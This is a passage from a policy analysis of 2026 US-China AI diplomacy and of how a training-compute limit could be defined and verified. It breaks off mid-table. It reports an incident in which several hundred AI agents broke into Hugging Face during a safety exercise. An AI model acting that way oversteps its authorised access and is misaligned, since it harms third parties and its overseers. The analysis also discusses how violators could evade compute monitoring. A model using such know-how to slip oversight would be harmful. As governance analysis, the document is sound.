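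Trump then tried to bring China into talks between leaders. He met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) describes denuclearisation as Trump's stated goal. The three men talked for a little over an hour. According to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), their declaration has four numbered points, and the last is about nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They also promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". They set no limits, named no negotiators and gave no start date for the dialogue.

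The most specific terms came from a Fox News interview that morning. Trump said he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut his own by 2,000 in return, which he called "a hard thing". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. The omission may have been a small opening, but the question Trump described is much the same demand with a number attached, and Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports that China still insists on it. With only about 600 warheads, China has little reason to drop the demand without getting something large in return.

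Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three countries to communicate in a crisis. His foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials would keep coordinating at working level, The Korea Times reported. The Russians were more cautious. Ryabkov told reporters the next day that the meeting could become a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, according to РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026). A week after the summit, Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, said the governments had not planned any separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks. He added that their foreign ministries could arrange the next steps themselves, according to Башинформ's *Ушаков* (2026).

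The leaders in Shenzhen gave their officials a much weaker start than Obama and Medvedev gave their negotiators in 2009. It was closer to what the Singapore summit produced, although the statement there at least put the American secretary of state in charge of the next round. But the Shenzhen leaders did not make their dialogue conditional on a larger bargain, so officials can begin with something small.

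The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with advance notice of missile launches, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and Russia already have such an agreement, as do Russia and China, but the United States and China do not. Beijing has, however, voluntarily warned Washington about two tests in the Pacific since 2024. China could also set up a round-the-clock centre like those the Americans and Russians use to exchange messages. Gottemoeller would prioritise a technical discussion of what each country may do under its moratorium on nuclear tests, possibly with joint experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. American and Chinese officials have already met quietly this year to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing.

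The European Council on Foreign Relations also considers a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for all three countries. China would probably stay below that even if it loaded every launcher it has, so the ceiling would barely constrain it. But without verification the arrangement could become unstable.

Other disputes could stop even these modest talks. China and the United States last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing refused to continue because Washington was selling arms to Taiwan. Washington broke off its strategic dialogue with Moscow when Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian officials have asked to include Britain and France in any multilateral talks, but both countries have resisted because their arsenals are much smaller.

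## What have leaders and experts agreed about AI so far?

Since 2023, American and Chinese leaders have agreed to hold talks about AI, to warn each other of dangerous incidents, and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to any limit on how companies or armies build AI.

### Biden and Xi

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Afterwards the White House announced that the two governments would hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The leaders acted before any official channel on the subject existed. They did not promise to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads, though press reports before the meeting had suggested they would.

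Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. China's foreign ministry led the Chinese side, with support from the country's science and industry ministries, economic planners and internet regulator. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

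The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, which reports took to mean mainly export controls on chips. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again before Biden left office. But Chinese and American diplomats co-sponsored each other's non-binding resolutions on AI at the United Nations that year.

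On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials had called for this before the leaders met. In May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise, which the United States, Britain and France had already made. Both governments included the statement in their published summaries of the Lima meeting. It was easy to agree because neither country was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. The two governments did not define human control or set up talks on how to show that they were complying.

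### From Beijing to Washington

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework. In Washington, former officials quoted by Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* defended the dialogue, arguing that it would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could reach the same conclusion, which would give them a reason to disclose little.

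The talks began just before Xi's return visit in September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during a round of trade consultations. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had focused on an incident channel in his preparatory meetings with Chinese officials. So the leaders promised a dialogue in May, officials worked out something modest over the summer, and the leaders announced it in September. Of the steps so far, this came closest to the normal route in arms control.

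But in 2024 the Americans had sent security and technology specialists, whereas in 2026 the officials who negotiate tariffs were also handling AI. Bessent has direct access to Trump and can settle things quickly, but he is less likely to have people around him who know how an AI agent escapes from a test environment. A breakdown over trade could also disrupt the AI talks.

Trump had lowered expectations before the summit. He wrote that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to an AFP story in Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi publicly showed more interest in cooperation. At the White House on 24 September, he said the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, and that they should work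 together to prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also reached agreements on tariffs, farm trade and investment, but neither government publicly made one agreement conditional on another. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* found no major breakthrough, though analysts in the article thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

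### What counts as an incident, and who answers?

Neither government has explained what would trigger the channel, what information they would exchange, or when it would start operating. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, described different incidents it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that the governments notify each other when an autonomous agent gets into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

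The choice between Triolo's and Chan's triggers would have mattered this summer, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo's would have required Washington to tell Beijing, even though an American company's software had attacked an American platform, while Chan's probably would not have.

A government also cannot report an incident it does not know about. Triolo pointed out that each country would first need to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own government. Only then could the two countries agree on a threshold for telling each other. Even the company may be slow to find out. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been Chinese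 systems, Beijing might have spent that week wondering whether the United States government was behind the attack. A useful channel would therefore have to let governments ask questions as well as send confirmed reports.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks with AI. Notification suits accidents better, since a government that has ordered an attack is unlikely to announce it. But the victim may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

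The channel also needs people to run it. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies, but neither government has named an agency. Whoever runs the channel will need authority to answer, because having a channel does not guarantee that the other side will respond. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between defence ministers and China refused.

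It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Officials expected to hold it around the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen, and the experts had modest but realistic hopes for it, such as a first exchange about recent incidents and safety practices. Trump and Xi discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen, and either government could count that as the promised exchange.

The governments publicised other meetings that month. The Board of Trade, which the two presidents had agreed on in May, first met by video on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a working group on encounters at sea met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top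 Pentagon official says* (2026). If AI officials had held a substantial round of talks, that would probably have been made public too.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the American network NPR, noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. On television the same day, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

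The Chinese account is a readout in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The September wording comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments. The table compares the Chinese readout with the American statements, and the September texts with each other.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
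|---|---|---|
| September: the forum | The two countries "established" a US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | They agreed "on the establishment of" a China-US AI Dialogue |
| September: next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| September: the channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen: shared risks | The two presidents will create "joint guardrails" | The two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against safety risks |
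| Shenzhen: human control | Humans involved in military decisions; no autonomous major military action | AI should always remain under human control; no reference to military use |
| Shenzhen: next step | No terms or dates for the guardrails | An action plan for the whole relationship, with no details or dates |
| Shenzhen: where it appears | Press conference and television interview | Official readout |

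The September texts match almost line by line, apart from Trump's name for the technology, so officials had evidently agreed on the wording. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which suggests they counted the talks before the summit as the first.

The Shenzhen accounts do not match in this way. In the Chinese readout, "the two sides agreed" only on the action plan, and the sentence about AI and human control is attributed to Xi alone. In Xinhua's longer Korean-language version, Trump says the countries should cooperate more on farm goods, energy and super intelligence, but this too is one leader's remark. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* nevertheless cited the readout in reporting that both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI, which is a generous reading of it.

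Nothing in the Chinese account contradicts Bessent. Xi may well have nodded at a principle that his officials thought "human control" already covered. They may also have preferred not to put a limit on the Chinese military in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. VOA found no written statement of the military understanding from either government. Both governments included the 2024 nuclear sentence in their readouts, so the promise made in Shenzhen is broader, but the evidence for it is weaker.

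Bessent worded the promise in three ways, and its breadth depends on which wording is used. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human. An air-defence system that picks out and fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the first rule, but probably not the other two. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

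Liao worried about the opposite case, in which a human formally decides but relies on the machine because there is no time for anything else. He thought clear limits should define which decisions must stay with people. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. An outside observer of a missile strike could hardly tell whether an officer had considered the target for ten minutes or two seconds.

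Trump's position on regulation may be consistent, though it seems to shift with his audience. He told the economic summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and a day later he promised guardrails. He could mean that he would accept rules that he and Xi make but not rules from an international body. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington appeared to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Bessent gave a similar account, insisting that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. This stance should make a narrow rule on military use easier to agree on than a ceiling on capabilities.

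Both governments have left the next step to officials. Xi called diplomacy between leaders irreplaceable, but added that communication between their teams had to follow. Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan, told Global Times (2026) that working teams should now put the leaders' earlier understandings into practice. But the teams have no published mandate on guardrails. Even the action plan is vague, and *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026), an issue of the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, found little else new in the readout.

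Some observers think this suits Beijing. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), said Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". That may be right about trade, where delay has preserved a truce China likes. It is less convincing about AI, because Trump was the one who wanted to leave the subject where it was in September. The two are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials a deadline but little time.

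### The international summits

On 1 November 2023, two weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there. They recognised that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. Britain published the text on the opening day, so diplomats had finished it before most of the leaders arrived.

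The declaration contained no limits, but useful work followed. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The summit also commissioned a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes. The resulting network met in San Francisco that November, and its members have since tested models together to compare their methods.

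China is not in that network. It attended the Seoul summit but did not join the 27 other countries whose ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. Those thresholds would have been the closest thing to a limit, but governments had not agreed on any by the next summit. In Seoul, 16 companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, separately promised to set their own thresholds. Several have published them, so the companies have made more progress on this than the ministers.

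The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, was broader and more political. China signed its declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The fourth summit, in India in February 2026, gave more attention to spreading the benefits of AI. By then safety was one of many subjects rather than the only one, as it had been at Bletchley.

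Bengio's project, the International AI Safety Report, has lasted better. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full report came out in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, reviewing what researchers know about AI's capabilities, the harm it could cause and ways to reduce that harm. The advisory panel included nominees from both the United States and China.

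This report is the closest thing the summits have to an expert arm, but it does a different job from an arms control delegation. Its writers summarise evidence and deliberately avoid recommending policies. Governments have not asked them to find terms for an agreement, and they have no power to trade concessions. The report can give negotiators a shared description of the problem, which is useful when two governments use different names for the technology, but it cannot set the number of chips a country may run.

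### Have the declarations led to working bodies?

The international summits have done better at this than the American and Chinese presidents. One reason is that the governments at Bletchley could set up institutes at home, with their own money and staff, without anyone else's consent. They linked these institutes later. The incident channel needs somebody at both ends, so one government cannot set it up alone.

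When Washington and Beijing have promised to meet, they have usually met at least once. The November 2023 promise led to the Geneva meeting six months later, and the May 2026 promise led to the September talks four months later. The 2024 nuclear statement had no such follow-up, and nobody had asked officials to act on it. Bessent's military rule could easily end up without follow-up too, since the presidents apparently agreed on a principle without telling anyone to define it.

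These are only a few cases, and holding a meeting is a weak measure of success. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, because China believes it can still catch up in AI. But he also thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

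Talks between the American and Chinese militaries show what going a bit further would involve. Their maritime working group has an established subject, regular meetings and officers who know the encounters they discuss. They are also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing revealed after the September summit. Even that has gone slowly, partly because American officials disagree among themselves, as The Korea Times relayed in early December.

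## What would experts have to settle before a limit on compute or training could work?

Suppose Trump and Xi made their promised guardrails specific by signing one sentence: "Neither side will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP." A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Unlike the understanding on human control, this sentence would set a numerical limit. The 1974 Vladivostok agreement also set numerical limits, and the US and Soviet governments then argued for years about which weapons it covered.

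*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to write out such a limit. It contains a draft treaty, with definitions and commentary, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people until it is safe, because it fears human extinction. The treaty's limit is therefore strict, at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred times lower than the one in the leaders' sentence. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) was an earlier draft with a similar aim. Governments that wanted a milder limit would still need most of the same definitions.

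Scher and colleagues measure computing power in H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, and assume that chips run at about half their top speed. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, and 100,000 would take 12 days.

### What counts as training one model?

Experts would even have to agree on how to count FLOP. Chips can calculate with long, precise numbers or with short, rough ones, and they do more operations per second with short ones. If the treaty counted a short operation as half of a standard one, a company could switch to short numbers and do twice as many operations under the same limit. Scher and colleagues count either the total number of operations or the equivalent in standard 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so no operation counts for less than a standard one.

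Negotiators then have to decide what counts as one training run. A company could stop at 9 × 10²⁵, save the model, and start again the next day under a new name. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. This includes pre-training, the first long stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It also includes fine-tuning on particular tasks and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software adjusts it according to the results. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ for everything after pre-training.

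But it has no rule for adding up rounds of this later training. Ten rounds of 9 × 10²² would each stay under the limit, although inspectors might refuse to approve them. The obvious fix is to keep a running total for each model and carry that total over to any model built from it.

A running total needs a starting point, so a treaty needs a rule for models trained before it takes effect. Without one, a company could train an enormous model the week before and keep improving it afterwards. Scher and colleagues treat all further training of such models as post-training, so the limit of 10²³ applies. They estimated that 50 to 100 models were already above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers had published the parameters of many of these for anyone to download, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them.

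Synthetic data is harder to account for. Developers can have an existing model write text or solve problems, and then train a new model on the results. Producing that material does not adjust any model's parameters, so under the MIRI definition it appears not to count, even if it takes more computing than the training itself. Counting all of it would be difficult, because the web contains a lot of AI-written text and a company cannot know how much computing went into it. A workable rule might count only data made for a particular run, but then one company could make the data and sell it to another. Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at a problem rather than into adjusting the model afterwards.

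The leaders' sentence also leaves out the computing used to run a finished model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, another MIRI paper. Models that reason step by step also get better results when they run for longer, so a developer at the training limit could still improve its results. If dangerous performance takes a large cluster, inspectors will probably be watching that cluster already, but if a few chips are enough, the treaty would have to cover far more sites.

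Developers can also split one training run across several sites. The MIRI draft requires monitoring for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s if they are in one place, have fast connections between them, or work together over a network. The last condition covers distributed training, but someone still has to detect it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled violator might disguise the traffic.

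Finally, "neither side" is ambiguous, because companies do most of the training. If an American company rents a data centre in a third country, the two governments could disagree about whose run it is. Under the MIRI draft, each government must bind everyone in its jurisdiction and report any planned run above 10²² FLOP to a joint technical body, along with the code, the data and the estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. Either government could then veto a product from the other country's companies before it was built. A government that wanted only the leaders' higher limit could ask for much less, such as a declaration when a run passes one-tenth of that limit.

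### FLOP, chips, power or capabilities?

The SALT negotiators counted launchers, which were easier to observe than warheads. Negotiators on AI would also have to choose whether to limit what they can observe or the capabilities that concern them.

| Unit | What it makes visible | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per run | The size of a run, which the developer can estimate beforehand | Better algorithms; computing spent on running models; anything the developer hides |
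| Number of chips | The most computing a site or country could do | What the chips are doing |
| Data-centre power | Large sites, from satellite images and electricity records | Whether a site does AI work at all; gains in chip efficiency |
| Tested capabilities | What a finished model can do | Everything until there is a model to test; abilities that the tests fail to bring out |

Governments worry about AI capabilities, and Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit those directly. They chose to limit FLOP instead because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also uses pre-training compute as a stand-in, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base the rules on it.

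Testing a finished model may also come too late. The parameters of the largest public models take up about one terabyte, so anyone who has them can copy them quickly. Barnett doubts that a government could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Tests are therefore better for deciding whether a company may release a model than for preventing its creation. A treaty could combine tests with a FLOP threshold that determines which models need testing.

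Proposals differ widely on where to set a limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limits or for ways of checking them. Only four set a ceiling on training compute: MIRI's is 10²⁴ operations, another is 10²⁵ and two are 10²⁷, so the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Two proposals also limit processing speed, one to 10¹⁹ operations per second and the other to 10²⁰. A machine running non-stop at the lower speed would take about three years to reach 10²⁷ operations, which would give other governments time to notice.

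A high ceiling is much easier to check than a low one. MIRI chose 16 H100s as the largest unmonitored group because a group that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ and the same two-year margin, governments could ignore groups of up to about 1,600 chips. Leaders who chose the higher ceiling would need far fewer inspections, but they would also allow models that MIRI considers too dangerous to build.

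### How quickly would a fixed limit wear out?

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If algorithms become more efficient by a factor of g each year, then after t years a given number of FLOP achieves what once took gᵗ times as many. To keep the same effect, governments would have to divide the limit by gᵗ.

| Improvement per year | Gain after one year | Gain after three years | What 10²⁶ would have to become after three years |
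|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2x | 8x | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3x | 3x | 27x | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6x | 6x | 216x | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60x | 60x | 216,000x | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of 2x to 6x for annual efficiency gains, taken from a 2024 study. Barnett collected estimates from 3x to 60x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. It found faster efficiency gains than earlier work had, but the results were broadly consistent. A rate of 60x may not last for three years. Even so, nobody negotiating today could say whether a limit would need to fall by a factor of eight or of several hundred over that time.

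These estimates may also overstate how much progress would continue under a limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and data. If progress came mainly from larger runs, a ceiling on their size would slow it down. This is the best reason to think a limit could last. But the evidence is partly extrapolated, and it concerns pre-training. Developers have since found large gains in reinforcement learning and in running models for longer.

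Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at 3x a year. Such a change could go unnoticed for months between annual reviews.

A falling threshold also makes cheating easier. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. After two years of progress at 3x per year, the same site could train an equally capable model in about 130 days, or in about a month at 6x per year.

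The treaty therefore needs a way to change the limit. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower a limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless an executive council approves it. The council would at first consist only of the United States and China, and each could veto the change. A government that had just found a better algorithm would have an obvious reason to veto it. Negotiators could instead make the limit fall by a set factor each year unless both governments agreed to stop it. They would probably also want to put the limit in an annex, so that an American president would not have to return to the Senate for each revision.

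MIRI's other answer is to slow the progress by banning research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Medium-sized runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The ban would be much more intrusive than a limit on training, and harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, but concedes that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Interviews with researchers would also become less useful once AI systems could do the research. Leaders who reject the ban should expect to revise their limit often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that FLOP limits will need continuous adjustment and, eventually, capability tests alongside them.

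### How could each side check?

Governments would first need to know where the chips are. The MIRI draft gives them 120 days to move every group of more than 16 H100s into declared facilities and to register the chips' type, number and location, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from these factories to a declared data centre. But China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access there too.

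Existing chips are harder to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still think roughly a million chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of the records.

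Satellites can help find the largest sites. A facility with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all those below it. Electricity records are also of limited use, because cryptocurrency mines and factories draw a lot of power around the clock too.

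All this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a government secretly running a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one with 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. A site of that size could break the leaders' limit in under two weeks. Satellites are far from able to find groups of 17 chips, as MIRI requires. Finding them would depend on sales records, police powers and informants, and the two governments would have to trust each other's police to look.

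At declared sites, inspectors would need to find out what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes one approach. The operator declares its work and saves copies of the model along the way. Inspectors pick a segment, rerun it on computers they trust, and check whether they get the same result. They also use power meters to estimate how much computing the whole site has done. If the declared work accounts for only 70 per cent of that computing, the operator has to explain the rest. Devices that record the traffic between chips could provide a second check, because large-scale training requires chips to exchange data constantly.

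Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of evidence, so that a violator would have to defeat all of them. Three depend on people and could start soon, but the technical ones need more work.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Established practice in other fields | Evidence of how well they would work for AI |
| Satellite images | Works for large, unconcealed sites | A way to identify small ones |
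| Chip register | Sales records and public estimates | A legal duty to report; MIRI allows 120 days |
| Security features inside chips | Some leading chips can already attest to what they run | Protection against a determined government; two to five years for robust new features |
| Traffic recorders and power sensors | The basic technology | Designs that both sides trust; perhaps several months to build and install |
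| Jointly guarded data centre | Nothing yet | A design, a site and an agreement on who runs it |

The estimate of several months is the best case in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025). They conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after a few years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues are also optimistic, but warn that people could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a list of open problems. The two studies are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage worked on both, and Scher contributed to the Oxford one. Neither team had tested a complete system against a government that was trying to cheat.

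If a limit had to start sooner, inspectors would need to be inside the data centres. MIRI's fallback is to switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify and check that those chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a regime with this fallback technically sufficient for declared sites. They are probably right, but switching off the chips would be expensive because the same chips also run the AI services that companies sell.

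### When inspections reveal too much

Inspectors who can see enough to catch a violation may also see things that their government could use in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason countries so rarely agree to limit weapons. A deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

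In their model, one state could arm in secret while another watches it. If the watcher has to rely on spies and satellites, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects one that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. S is the two states' combined saving from avoiding an arms race or war. G is the cheater's gain from success, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ is the weight both states put on the next period. With the invented values δ = 0.9, λ = 0.2, k = 0.2, S = 1 and G = 4, the watcher needs at least a 47 per cent chance of detection. If its satellites and spies give it only 30 per cent, the deal needs inspections. But inspections may improve the watcher's prospects in a conflict so much that it would rather use what it learns than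 keep the deal.

In the model, everyone finds out as soon as a secret effort succeeds. A government could hide a newly trained AI system for months, so it may be more tempted to cheat on an AI limit.

Coe and Vaynman found the same dilemma in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it did so because it expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, and the two sides accepted inspections only when they would reveal little else. In the INF talks, the United States backed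 away from inspecting undeclared sites, which fits this pattern.

For AI, the conflict between inspection and secrecy is probably worst in military and intelligence data centres. An inspector checking for a forbidden training run might also learn what military or intelligence work the chips are doing. Commercial sites have secrets too, since a visitor who copied a model's parameters would have the model. The MIRI draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, but that depends on monitoring devices that nobody has yet proved secure.

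Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computing work without showing it to the other side. Hardware at the data centre produces a short code, called a cryptographic commitment, for each piece of data or software. The code reveals nothing about the original, but it will not match if anyone changes the original later. The operator then brings the original data to a separate data centre that both governments built and guard. Software there confirms that the data match the codes and tests whether the work followed the rules, and the two governments see only the result. In *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, Harack (2026) argues that tools like these could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of governments or companies.

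If this worked, it would ease the dilemma at declared sites but would not help find hidden ones. Each government would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the shared building or its chips, and nobody can fully inspect a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues suggest making the monitoring devices from older, simpler chips, which the two countries could manufacture together. They also recommend that governments keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors could visit later without seeing it.

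## How would a leaders' package on AI limits be likely to fare?

Trump and Xi would have to consider a training limit alongside their governments' other disagreements. They are due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026, for the fourth time that year, and AsiaOne reported that they would probably have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there. With so many issues to negotiate, they would be tempted to trade a concession on AI for one on something else.

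### What would be in the package?

The table lists the likely contents. The last column is a judgement about whether an item could stop the whole deal.

| Item | Washington's position | Beijing's position | Could it block a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit | Keep the American lead; "joint guardrails", not yet defined | Develop and govern AI together; no support for a slowdown | Yes, if the ceiling is low enough to matter |
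| Chip export controls | Sell China older chips only; stop its companies renting better ones abroad | End controls it calls coercion | Yes |
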